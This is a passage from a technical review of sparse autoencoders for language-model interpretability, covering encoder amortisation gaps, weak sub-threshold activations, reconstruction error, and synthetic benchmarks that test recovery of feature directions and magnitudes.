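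O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, they consider inputs with at most $K$ active features out of $N$, where $K \geq 2$, compressed into $M$ dimensions. They prove that an encoder made of one linear map and a fixed nonlinearity can't recover every intensity for all such inputs, even when $M$ is large enough for an ideal solver to do so.

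With three features in two dimensions, all possible sets of pre-activations lie in a single plane. The correct feature activations, with at most two features active, lie in three different planes, one for each pair of features. A nonlinearity that acts on each latent separately can't map the one plane correctly onto all three.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* assumes that features are either on or off and that the activation vector contains random noise. It proves that if a feature's direction overlaps another's without being parallel to it, no function of a single linear reading gives the exact probability that the feature is present. This result covers ReLU, JumpReLU, gated encoders with shared rows, and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold. The proof doesn't cover TopK, because whether a latent is selected depends on all the other readings, although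 a selected latent's value still comes from a single linear reading.

The paper gives the example of wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain is more likely and the sprinkler therefore less likely, even though the grass is just as wet. Similarly, how to interpret a latent's reading depends on what else is active.

Iteration could help because an iterative solver needs fewer dimensions than a linear readout for reliable recovery. Ignoring constant factors, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives $k \ln(N/k)$ dimensions for an iterative solver and $(k^2/\ln k)\ln(N/k)$ for a linear readout, where $N$ is the number of features and $k$ is the number active at once. For 34 active features out of 16,384, these come to about 210 and 2,000 dimensions, and the benchmark's 768 falls between them.

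However, the linear figure applies to a readout that works for every possible combination of active features. Shi and colleagues note that average accuracy can behave differently. For example, the classifiers with an F1 score of 0.974 used a linear readout and a cut-off in 768 dimensions.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on small synthetic problems, mostly with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three active at a time. When they supplied the true directions, an encoder with a hidden layer matched the true magnitudes nearly 10 per cent better than the SAE encoder, and solving for the magnitudes separately for each input did better still. Their score was a correlation, so it wouldn't detect magnitudes that were all too low by the same factor. They left JumpReLU and TopK to future work, so the results don't show how large the gap is for current encoders.

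On GPT-2 Small, the encoder with a hidden layer had a lower reconstruction error than the SAE (0.055 against 0.061) with fewer active latents (31 against 36). Automated explanations of its latents were also more accurate, with a median F1 score of 0.83 compared with about 0.6 for the SAE. Explanations of the latents from iterative sparse coding scored no higher than the SAE's, though the researchers think they had not tuned the method well.

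Better inference helps only if the directions are right. The iterative solver in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* did poorly with an SAE's learned directions, but with the true directions its correlation with the planted features was at least 0.95 for up to 10,000 features. Sparse coding that learned its directions from scratch also failed at large sizes, where its correlation fell to about 0.3.

The SAE that picks latents one at a time seemed to fit interference on the standard benchmark, and it did so more as overlap increased. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the benchmark from 1,536 dimensions to 256, making the features overlap more, this SAE explained more of the variance but matched the planted features less well. The other designs explained less of the variance as overlap increased.

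*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* introduces BeFOND, a method in which latents with overlapping directions suppress one another over repeated steps. On the synthetic benchmark, its recovery of the true directions declined only modestly as overlap increased. Removing the interactions between latents made recovery worse, especially at high overlap. On Gemma 2 2B, the best single BeFOND latent classified texts with 78.9 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 77.4 per cent for the best one-pass SAE trained on the same amount of data.

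BeFOND doesn't measure how strong a weak feature is, because it models each feature as either on or off. The value it gives a latent is the probability that the feature is present. A value of 0.5 means the feature is equally likely to be present or absent, not that it is active at half strength.

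## Whether activity below the threshold matters to the model

A threshold discards weak readings whether they come from features or from interference. If weak activity doesn't affect the language model's computation, an SAE can set it to zero without harm. Experiments on this question differ in what they remove, so a result from one may not hold for another.

Pruning removes the smallest positive latent values from a trained SAE's reconstruction, whereas a learned threshold discards pre-activations before they reach it. The reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$ includes any real activity the threshold discards, as well as the effects of features without a latent, wrong magnitudes and poor directions.

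### What weak activations mean

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained an L1 SAE with 4,096 latents on the MLP activations of a one-layer language model. One latent responds to Arabic script. When it is barely active, 25 per cent of the tokens are Arabic, compared with 98 per cent when its value is above 5. But Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of all tokens, so even when the latent is barely active, a token is about 190 times as likely as usual to be Arabic.

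When a rater scored 412 intervals of activation strength from 162 latents and neurons, stronger activations of a latent also fitted its overall interpretation better. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some decoder directions may lie at a slight angle to the right ones, which would cause inconsistent behaviour at low values. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) also notes that early SAE latents were easiest to interpret in their highest ranges.

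A poor fit at low values can also come from errors in the test. For a latent that responds to DNA sequences, Bricken and colleagues used an automatic check for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. They inspected examples where the latent and the check gave different results, and in all but two the text was DNA. Some sequences had failed the check only because they contained spaces. The latent also fired on a prefix that introduces DNA, and switching the latent off there made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed.

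Weak activations should have weaker effects than strong ones. In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the next-token scores is proportional to its magnitude, apart from a rescaling step. For deeper models, Bricken and colleagues support this only with heuristic arguments.

### Pruning and test-time thresholds

Weak activations can be useful to the model even when their meaning is vague. In an L1 SAE on layer 3 of Pythia-70m, zeroing every latent value below a single cut-off halved L0, but it also increased the squared error and raised the language model's prediction loss by about 0.08. Using a separate cut-off for each latent did worse. If the weak values had only been fitting noise, removing them should have increased the squared error without changing the prediction loss.

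The experiment had no random control, so we can't tell whether another change of the same size would also have worsened performance by 0.08. The L1 penalty had also already shrunk the pruned values, so the true intensities may have been higher.

Changing the cut-off of a trained SAE comes closer to testing whether sub-threshold readings matter. Balagansky and colleagues switched from a count to a fixed threshold, but L0 stayed at 64 on average, so their result is little evidence either way. Gao and colleagues raised $k$, which let discarded readings back in. Reconstruction soon got worse, but each reading returned at its full value, including interference, so the real activity among them could still be useful. He and colleagues' SAEs on Qwen3 provide some evidence that it is, since the model's predictions generally improved when the target L0 doubled.

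Averages over all tokens can also hide lost activity in particular features. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that many activations of rare features in TopK SAEs lie close to the cut-off, where a small change can switch them off. A JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, showed a similar pattern around its learned thresholds. A rare feature could therefore lose much of its activity with almost no effect on the average prediction loss.

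### Activation plateaus

A network that uses superposition probably needs to tolerate small disturbances, because interference would otherwise build up from layer to layer. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) tested GPT-2 Small for this tolerance. They rotated the activation vector for the last token of a ten-token text, early in the model, in random directions without changing its length. They measured the effect by KL divergence, which is zero when the next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they diverge from the original ones.

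The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which is a large disturbance because it moves the vector by $2\sin 20° \approx 0.68$ of its length. There was no such plateau when the rotation started from random vectors instead of real activations.

This is good evidence that the model tolerates diffuse noise, but weaker evidence that it is unaffected by a feature at low intensity. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so a random displacement typically has $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 4 per cent, of its length along any given direction. A random displacement of 0.68 of the vector's length therefore changes a typical feature by about 0.025 of that length. A weak feature's displacement lies entirely along one direction, and later layers may respond specifically to that direction.

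KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, so every curve starts out flat. A flat start alone therefore doesn't prove that the model has an internal threshold. But this effect can't explain why real activations have a wider plateau than random ones.

*Characterizing stable regions* (2024) describes similar regions in the residual stream. Small changes to the activation vector have little effect inside a region but a large effect at its boundary. Whether a weak feature matters may therefore depend on how close the rest of the activation vector is to a boundary.

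A 2025 follow-up, *Activation plateaus*, traced the effect through the layers of GPT-2 Large. The experiments used pairs of texts that differed only in their last token, and gradually changed the first text's activation vector into the second's. For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first text's output for much of the way, then switched abruptly. These plateaus became flatter with each layer. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed them, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. An almost identical pattern appeared in a version of the model without layer normalisation, the step that rescales activation vectors.

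For other pairs of texts, the output changed fairly steadily along the whole path. A weak feature that moves the activation vector along such a path would affect the output in proportion to its size, with no level below which the effect disappears.

SAE latents don't seem to capture everything that produces these plateaus. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activation vectors out of latents. Matching the statistics and geometry of real combinations of latents made the vectors behave more like real activations, but they still lacked the plateaus. The difference could come from weak activity that the SAE discards or from relations between latents that the construction didn't reproduce.

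### How small terms add up

Even if no single weak feature matters, many of them together might. Suppose an activation vector contains one feature with intensity 3 and 1,000 others with intensity 0.1, all in nearly perpendicular directions. The weak features have a joint length of

$$\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{1000} 0.1\, d_i\right\| \approx 0.1\sqrt{1000} \approx 3.2$$

so together they are longer than the strong feature. They contribute 10 of the 19 units of squared length. A JumpReLU SAE with $\lambda = 0.4$ would still discard all of them, because representing them would add 400 to the penalty and take only 10 off the squared error. Ma and colleagues' bound for the L1 penalty describes the same kind of loss, where a signal disappears because it is spread over many directions.

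Weak features can have a large joint length and still have little effect. A neuron whose weights point along their sum receives 3.2 from them, but one that reads a single weak feature receives 0.1, and one with random weights of length 1 in 2,560 dimensions typically receives about 0.06. The weak features matter most if a later component has learned to add them up.

The effect on the output depends on alignment in the same way. Say each of the 1,000 features alone causes a KL divergence of $10^{-7}$, which is far too small to notice. If they shift the predictions in unrelated ways, the total is about $1000 \times 10^{-7} = 0.0001$. If they all shift the predictions the same way, the shifts add before squaring, and the total is about $1000^2 \times 10^{-7} = 0.1$. Testing one latent at a time could therefore find no effect even if the latents have a considerable joint effect.

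### What the whole reconstruction error does

Experiments on the reconstruction error measure the combined effect of weak activity and much else. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) re-examined Gurnee's puzzling finding that replacing an activation vector in GPT-2 Small with its SAE reconstruction changed the predictions much more than moving the vector the same distance in a random direction. In the residual stream, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large, and shrinkage didn't account for the gap.

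A completely random direction is a poor control because real activation vectors vary much more along some directions than others, and the model is less sensitive to a displacement that ignores this structure. Lee and Heimersheim generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and used the difference between two of them as the random direction. This removed most of the gap. The two effects were nearly equal at layer 6, though the comparison varied considerably between layers.

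The better control shows that the error is not unusually harmful for its size, but the error can still be harmful, because a displacement in one of these more realistic directions also changes the predictions. Lee and Heimersheim also scaled the errors of different SAEs to the same length. Among ordinary SAEs, those with a lower L0 had errors that changed the output more. Sparser SAEs may therefore discard activity that matters more per unit of length, although the SAEs also differ in the directions they learned.

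Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate the error into its sources. They model it as

$$x - \hat{x} = \text{absent features} + \text{dense part} + \text{introduced error}$$

Absent features are those with no latent. The dense part is anything in the activation that isn't a sparse sum of directions, such as noise. The introduced error comes from latents whose directions or magnitudes are wrong. When a threshold discards a feature's weak activity, that activity counts as introduced error if the feature has a latent, and as part of the absent features otherwise.

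Nobody can observe these terms directly, so Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation vector to the error. Across SAEs on two Gemma 2 models, the map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance. The cosine similarity between this linear part and the activation vector was only about 0.5, so the linear part was not just length lost to shrinkage, which would point the same way as the vector.

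They expect the linear part to be mostly absent features and the dense part, and the remaining nonlinear part to be mostly introduced error. To check this, they treated SAE reconstructions as real activations and added known amounts of noise. Their estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise in the input, and their estimate of the introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise in the reconstruction. A version with purely random directions did not work as expected, so the check depends on real features being arranged much like the SAE's latents.

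Engels and colleagues then added each part back to the reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and measured how much of the lost predictive performance returned. Each part helped roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more than that. The nonlinear part therefore affects the model's predictions, and it should contain most of the discarded activity from known features. But it also contains false firings and inaccurate magnitudes, and correcting those would improve the predictions even if weak activity made no difference.

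The nonlinear part of the unexplained variance shrank as L0 increased. In middle layers, it stayed almost the same when the SAE had more latents but the same L0. This fits the idea that some of it is activity the SAE leaves out when fewer latents can be active. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit to choose latents better at the same L0, the unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5 per cent, and the nonlinear part hardly changed.

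The error can also carry information about a specific input. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* examines how Gemma 2 2B predicts the verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Replacing errors with their averages impaired this prediction much more in the residual stream than in MLP and attention outputs. Inserting the errors from a prompt that calls for the other verb form pushed the model towards that form.

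A commenter on the post suggests, much like the argument about small terms, that the errors may contain intermediate results that occupy several dimensions but have small magnitude. An SAE would need several latents to represent them and would reduce squared error only slightly by doing so, so training would leave them out. The commenter also raises a more mundane possibility, that restoring the error helps only because it returns the activation vector to a region the later layers can handle. The effect of errors from another prompt is hard to explain by this alone.

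*ScopeSAE* (2026), by contrast, reports that the language model predicted text better from its SAE's reconstructions than from the original activations. The paper splits the missing part of the activation into a component aligned with the prediction and one perpendicular to it, and attributes the improvement to the loss of the perpendicular component. The missing part had an average alignment of only 0.010 with the prediction, below the 0.018 expected for random vectors. It still contained something useful, because adding the aligned component back lowered the prediction loss by a further 0.111. Most SAEs make predictions worse, so the result may not carry over to them.

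### Testing sub-threshold activity alone

A decisive test would restore only the activity below the threshold and compare the effect with that of a random vector of the same length. It can't simply add back every positive reading that the threshold discarded. For $N$ latents with random directions in $d$ dimensions, the sum of all positive readings, each multiplied by its direction, is about

$$\frac{N}{2d}\,x$$

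In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, which has 16,384 features and 768 dimensions, this is more than ten times the original activation vector. Nearly all of it comes from strong features that many latents detect at once.

The right amount to restore for a latent that is off is the reconstruction error along the latent's direction, $r_i = w_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$. In the earlier example with the vector $(2.6, 0.8)$ and only latent 1 active, latent 2's reading is 2.2 but $r_2$ is 0.64. Adding the full reading made the reconstruction worse, while adding $r_2$ lowers the squared error from 0.64 to 0.23.

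For each latent, the test would collect inputs where its reading is just below its threshold, add $r_i w_i$ to the reconstruction and measure whether this brings the predictions closer to the model's original ones. The control would add a vector of the same length in a random direction with realistic covariance, as in Lee and Heimersheim's experiment. Repeating this at lower readings would show the level, if any, below which restoration stops helping. The test would also need to restore many latents together, fitting their amounts jointly so that activity shared by overlapping directions isn't counted twice.

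Starting from the reconstruction means that the rest of the error has already disturbed the model. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes editing the original activation vector instead and keeping its reconstruction error, so that an edit of size zero changes nothing. Here that would mean subtracting $r_i w_i$ from $x$. If the output then stays the same, the activity may be irrelevant, but according to the survey, another part of the model may also be carrying the same information.

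Researchers have run parts of this test. Lee and Heimersheim added the directions of inactive latents to activations in GPT-2 Small. These directions changed the output more than completely random directions of the same length, but whether they changed it more than the control with realistic covariance depended on the type of SAE and its L0. However, they chose latents at random from those inactive throughout the text, rather than latents just below their thresholds. Engels and colleagues restored real parts of the error, but not one latent at a time. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* left for future work the search for levels below which the output stops responding to a latent. It is unclear whether anyone has since run the complete test.

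## Tests against planted feature intensities

Experiments on a language model can't determine which weak latent activations come from features. With synthetic data, experimenters can compare each latent's magnitude with the intensity they planted, but most published tests of this kind don't include that comparison.

### Building the data

A synthetic activation vector follows the formula from the opening section, usually plus a constant offset, with directions and intensities that the experimenters choose.

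In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start with 16,384 random unit vectors in 768 dimensions and adjust them slightly to reduce overlap. They assign each feature a firing frequency, from 40 per cent of samples for the most common to 0.05 per cent for the rarest. For each sample, they draw one normally distributed number per feature, and the feature fires if its number exceeds a cut-off set by its frequency. The numbers are correlated across features, so some features tend to fire together.

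Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A child can fire only when its parent does (as "golden retriever" implies "dog"), and siblings never fire together. Each feature's intensity follows its own bell curve, cut off at zero. A child's intensity also scales with its parent's, so when a parent is 20 per cent above its average intensity, its child's intensity rises by 20 per cent.

After training the SAE, the experimenters compute the absolute cosine similarity between every decoder direction and every planted direction, then pair latents with features to maximize the total similarity.

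### What the usual scores leave out

The cosine similarity of matched directions doesn't involve the latent's values. The F1 score for firing uses only whether each value is zero. Explained variance depends on magnitudes, but only weakly. If every magnitude is 10 per cent too low and nothing else is wrong, the SAE still explains $1 - 0.1^2 = 99$ per cent of the variance.

An SAE could score well without measuring intensity. If its directions and supports were perfect but each latent always fired at its feature's average intensity, its cosine similarity and F1 would both be 1. By a rough calculation, it would also explain over 90 per cent of the variance on SynthSAEBench, because most planted intensities lie close to their feature's average.

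*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses SynthSAEBench to check whether the scores researchers use on language models track an SAE's true quality. It defines true quality by how well the SAE recovers feature directions and firings, so a score could pass this check even if it is insensitive to magnitude errors.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the correlation between latent values and planted intensities. This comes closer to measuring magnitude recovery, but it can't detect uniform shrinkage. One experiment also trains encoders directly on the planted intensities, with cosine similarity as the objective because squared error was less stable. Cosine similarity ignores scale too, so the training didn't push the outputs towards the right size.

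### A regression for each latent

A direct test collects the inputs on which a feature is present and fits a line to the values of its matched latent:

$$m = \alpha + \beta z + \text{scatter}$$

In a linear fit of latent magnitude $m$ against planted intensity $z$, an accurate latent has a slope $\beta$ of 1, an intercept $\alpha$ of 0 and little scatter. A slope below 1 means a proportional loss, and a negative intercept means a constant subtraction. Researchers should also report how often the latent stays at zero in each band of intensity, and how often it fires when the feature is absent.

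The planted intensity should go on the horizontal axis because it is known without error. If the latent's value were on that axis, interference would flatten the slope through regression dilution. Decoder directions should also have length 1, because otherwise the slope would depend on how they are scaled.

Misses, where the feature is present but the latent doesn't fire, can distort the fit whether we exclude them or include them as zeros. Take the JumpReLU latent from the earlier calculation, with no shrinkage, a threshold of 3.0 and interference with a spread of 0.95. Its true response has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Suppose its feature occurs equally often at intensities of 2, 3 and 4.5. If we fit only the inputs on which the latent fires, the slope is 0.51 and the intercept is 2.3, because weak instances of the feature pass the threshold only when interference inflates them.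 If we include the misses as zeros, the slope is 1.55 and the intercept is −2.6.

Fitting only the intensity bands where the latent almost never misses the feature avoids most of this problem. Here those are the bands above about 5, where the latent misses under 2 per cent of occurrences and the remaining inflation is under 1 per cent.

For a feature without interference, the earlier derivations predict these results:

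| Encoder | Slope | Intercept | Intensities missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, loss in the offset | 1 | $-\lambda/2$ | Below $\lambda/2$ |
| L1, loss in the gain | Below 1 | 0 | None |
| Gated | 1 | 0 | Below the gate's cut-off |
| JumpReLU | 1 | 0 | Below $\sqrt{\lambda}$ |
| TopK | 1 | 0 | Depends on what else is active |

A trained L1 latent may combine the patterns in the first two rows. TopK misses should become gradually less frequent as intensity rises, because the cut-off differs between inputs. BatchTopK with a fixed threshold should resemble JumpReLU, except that latents that use a positive offset to pass the shared threshold would have a positive intercept. Interference adds scatter in every design and can lower the slope through regression dilution.

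### The nearest existing measurements

No published study appears to report slope, intercept and misses together for these encoders. Wieciech and colleagues come closest by reporting scale factors. For a gated SAE with enough latents, they found factors of 1.02 for positive intensities and 1.04 for negative ones, close to the predicted slope of 1.

However, a single factor can't distinguish a constant loss from a proportional one. The factors also multiply the estimates to match the planted values, so interference in the estimates lowers the factors. For a feature at 4.5 with an interference spread of 0.95, a least-squares fit in this direction gives an unbiased latent a factor of 0.96 instead of 1. A latent that was 4 per cent too low would then appear unbiased.

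Cui and colleagues measured the squared error between planted intensities and latent values for ReLU SAEs, with 200 features in 20 dimensions. They compared a standard SAE with one trained to give more weight to the entries of the activation vector that vary most. When many features were active at once, the weighted SAE had lower error in the intensities, but both reconstructed the vectors about equally well, so the difference in magnitude accuracy was not visible in the reconstruction error. The squared error in the intensities combines shrinkage, interference and misses, so it can't be used to tell which of them improved.

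Chaudhry and colleagues applied their version of the norm ratio to synthetic data with 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions. In the hardest setting, any two directions had an inner product of about 0.9. A TopK SAE with an L0 of 16 had a norm ratio of 0.996, which suggests almost no shrinkage, but 97.7 per cent of its latents were dead and it explained only 47 per cent of the variance. The component shared by the directions probably made up most of each vector's length, so a few latents could reproduce the length without separating the features.

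### SynthSAEBench results

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs with 4,096 latents each, on 200 million samples, at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 score, about 0.88. These use BatchTopK but must also reconstruct the input from only their first 128, first 512 and first 2,048 latents, which encourages the early latents to learn general features. They also learned the best directions, although they reconstructed the input poorly.

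JumpReLU and BatchTopK had nearly identical F1 scores at an L0 of 20 and 25, and their scores for feature directions and explained variance were very close. This fits the theory that both apply a threshold without shrinking the activations that pass it, but none of these scores measures how accurately they recover feature magnitudes.

The supervised classifiers that reached an average F1 of 0.974 had a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. Their scores are not fully comparable with those of the SAEs, because the classifiers covered the 4,096 most common features and used labelled data to tune a threshold for each, while the SAE score averages over whichever features the latents matched. The SAEs also had a quarter as many latents as there were features, which makes a latent more likely to mix several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because they expect SAEs for language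 models to have fewer latents than the model has features.

The experiment most relevant to magnitudes varies how much each feature's intensity fluctuates. In the standard data, a feature without a parent typically has a standard deviation of about 0.6 around an average of 4 to 5. The experiment gives all features the same standard deviation and raises it from 0.5 to 10, with the SAEs' L0 fixed at 25. The results are shown only as curves. As the variation increased, every design recovered directions better but had a lower F1 score. Explained variance also fell at high variation.

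The two scores diverge because they depend on different inputs. When intensities average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 10, about 6 per cent of occurrences exceed 20. These stand out from the interference and dominate the squared error, so the SAE can learn the feature's direction from them. Most other occurrences become harder to detect because the interference spread roughly doubles, from 0.95 to 2.1 by the earlier formula. Keeping false firings as rare as before would mean raising the threshold from 3.0 to about 6.6, and 58 per cent of occurrences would fall below it.

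Part of the fall in F1 may be an artefact of how the benchmark defines firing. It counts a feature as firing whenever the random draw selects it, even if its intensity is then cut off at zero, which happens in about a third of cases at a standard deviation of 10. If the experiment used that definition, even a perfect detector would have an F1 of only about 0.8.

At high variation, L1 SAEs recovered directions better than any other design, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why. A design can therefore recover directions most accurately despite a known bias in its magnitudes, and ranking designs by direction could even reverse their ranking by magnitude.

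This version of the data would also suit the regression test best, because its intensities range up to 20. A slope of 0.9 is hard to tell from an intercept of −0.45 when intensities stay between 4 and 5, since both subtract about 0.45. At an intensity of 20, the slope subtracts 2 and the intercept still subtracts only 0.45.

### Good reconstruction without the features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests SAEs under favourable settings. The data has 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and intensities mostly near 1. Each SAE has 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so its width and target sparsity match the data.

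When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about two thirds of the variance. Counting any match with a cosine above 0.8, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. When frequencies varied widely, all four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them belonging to the most common features.

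A short calculation shows why reconstruction is such weak evidence here. Scale an input to length 1 and project it onto 3,200 random directions that have nothing to do with the features. The projections have a standard deviation of 0.1, but the 20 largest all exceed 0.25, and their squares add up to about 1.6. Multiplying each of the 20 directions by its projection and adding them gives a vector with length 1.6 along the input and a squared length of about 1.5 perpendicular to it. With the best overall scale, this vector explains

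$$\frac{1.6^2}{1.6^2 + 1.5} \approx 63\%$$

of the input. An SAE can therefore come close to the reported two thirds with random directions and a sensible gain. Its latent magnitudes would then measure chance overlaps with the input.

TopK recovers directions well, but that doesn't imply its magnitudes are accurate either. Interference in this data has a spread of nearly half a typical intensity. If an encoder projected each input onto the 3,200 true directions and kept the 20 largest readings, only about 7 of the 20 would belong to features that were present. Training could improve on this only a little, because all features are equally common and the encoder has no particular source of interference to avoid.

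Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* how an SAE can reconstruct its inputs perfectly with the wrong latents. They analyse inputs so sparse that usually only one feature is active. The error is then zero whenever the SAE reproduces each feature's direction, however many latents it uses. For example, a feature with intensity $g$ along $(1, 0)$ equals $0.625g$ along $(0.8, 0.6)$ plus $0.625g$ along $(0.8, -0.6)$. Two latents with those directions leave no error, although neither has the right direction or magnitude. A strict limit on L0 discourages this solution but doesn't rule it out if the limit still allows extra latents.

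### Matched latents that never fire

A latent can also have almost exactly the right direction but never fire when its feature occurs. In the TopK SAE with an L0 of 4, Bal matched each of the 22 features that the toy network represents to the latent with the closest direction, ignoring sign, and tested that latent on 500 inputs containing only that feature. All 22 matches had a cosine above 0.90, but two of the latents, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, never fired. The regression test would give each of these two a slope of zero and a miss rate of 100 per cent.

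This happens because the network stores some features in opposite directions along the same axis. Doing so adds little error to the toy network's output, because it passes through a ReLU. When one feature of the pair is active, it pushes the other's output below zero, and the ReLU sets that output to zero.

Features 1 and 8 point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.9998. One SAE latent points towards feature 1. It fires every time feature 1 occurs alone, but when feature 8 occurs alone, its pre-activation is negative and it outputs zero. The score ignores sign, so this latent counts as recovering both features. Training the SAE better would only bring the latent's cosine with feature 1 closer to 1.

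The autoencoder also recovers feature 1's magnitude less accurately when both features occur together, because they partly cancel, as in the earlier example from Cui and colleagues. This affects about 5 per cent of feature 1's occurrences in Bal's data, so it would produce large outliers more than a change in slope.

The latent's direction can still be used to control feature 8, even though monitoring the latent would never detect the feature. When Bal forced the latent to a negative value, the network's output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average.

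Bal concludes that the SAE learned one latent for each shared axis, but the audit checks only the closest match for each feature, so a different latent may represent feature 8. With 128 latents for 22 features, the SAE had room for one pointing the other way, and training on squared error strongly favors learning one. If that latent's cosine were 0.999, the matching procedure would still choose the wrong latent, which scored 0.9997. The gated SAEs of Wieciech and colleagues measured both signs accurately once they had two latents per axis. Matching by signed cosine, or by which latent fires with the feature, would settle whether another latent represents feature 8.

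Bal also reports a much higher failure rate of 77 per cent (17 of 22 closest matches) for a deliberately degraded TopK SAE with an L0 of 13. Most of these matches were poor to begin with, and only one of the 17 had a cosine above 0.90. In a later run with stricter control of numerical rounding, 18 matches had a cosine above 0.90, and three of the 18 matched latents never fired.

### How far the results transfer

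Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present SynthSAEBench as a minimum standard, because an SAE that fails when every feature is a linear direction by construction is unlikely to work on a language model. The benchmark also reproduces several patterns seen in SAEs for language models, including that JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform almost equally well and that SAEs do worse than supervised classifiers.

This reasoning holds only if the synthetic data is no harder than the real data in other ways. We can compare them roughly by the spread of interference relative to a typical intensity. By the earlier formula, this is 0.21 for SynthSAEBench and 0.45 for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. It would be 0.29 for Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions and perhaps 200 active features. A failure in the *Sanity Checks* setting may therefore not carry over to a language model.

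The ranking of designs also changes from one test to another. Tang and colleagues built a benchmark with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and about 10 active at a time, so interference is low. They count a feature as recovered if an encoder row has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it.

| Test | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sanity Checks*, equal frequencies | 99.9% | 0.1% | Almost none |
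| *Sanity Checks*, varied frequencies | 43% | 7–9% | 7–9% |
| Tang and colleagues | 84.9% | 84.8% | 0% |

TopK and BatchTopK perform equally in one test and at opposite extremes in another. JumpReLU recovers nothing in the easiest data but matches BatchTopK on SynthSAEBench. For that benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU's initial threshold and bandwidth to suit synthetic data, so poor settings probably explain at least part of its failure elsewhere. A ranking from a single synthetic test is therefore weak evidence about the designs themselves.

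Scores can be hard to compare even within one study. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) varies how similar the planted directions are. It warns against comparing raw recovery scores across those settings, because one learned direction can be close to several true directions when the true directions are similar.

The main uncertainty for magnitudes is how intensities are distributed. SynthSAEBench uses bell curves, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a log-normal distribution, Tang and colleagues use a shifted exponential, and Bal uses a uniform distribution. Nobody knows which of these, if any, resembles the distribution in a language model. The choice matters most for misses, because it determines how many occurrences lie near the threshold. Slopes and intercepts should transfer better to language models, since they depend mostly on the penalty and the activation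 function.

Two of these studies also looked for the same failures in real models. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose encoder or decoder directions stayed at or near random values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, and the ordinary ones scored 0.90. Classifiers that used a few latents scored 0.69 with the restricted SAEs and 0.72 with the ordinary ones. As in the synthetic data, SAEs could score well without learning the right directions.

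Bal tested a published SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts, estimating each concept's direction from eight prompts that contained it and eight that didn't. Only seven concepts had a latent whose cosine similarity with the estimated direction was at least 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired on its concept. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The SAE may merge unrelated features, but estimating directions from so few prompts could also produce this pattern.

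## One intensity split across several range-specific latents

Tests that plant features at known intensities usually pair each feature with one latent. But an SAE can also represent a single graded quantity with several latents, each active over part of the range. A latent for mild intensities is then inactive when the quantity is high, and anyone reading only that latent would conclude that the feature had disappeared.

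### Why a straight ray gives no reason to split

If a feature at intensity $g$ contributes $g\,d$ to the activation vector, one latent with direction $d$ can reproduce every intensity without error. Two latents that share this direction and divide the range, with one active at a time, would do equally well. The split lowers neither squared error nor L0, and it uses up an extra latent. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) uses this arrangement as its formal model of splitting. The "children" have the same decoder direction as the "parent", each is active on its own share of the inputs, and their values add up to the parent's.

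A single latent can't easily confine itself to part of a straight ray. Its pre-activation is

$$p = g\,(e \cdot d) + c$$

which rises or falls steadily with $g$. If it rises, a latent that has switched on stays on at every higher intensity. If it falls, the latent is on at low intensities but also at $g = 0$, so it fires on inputs without the feature. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, give the general rule that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary.

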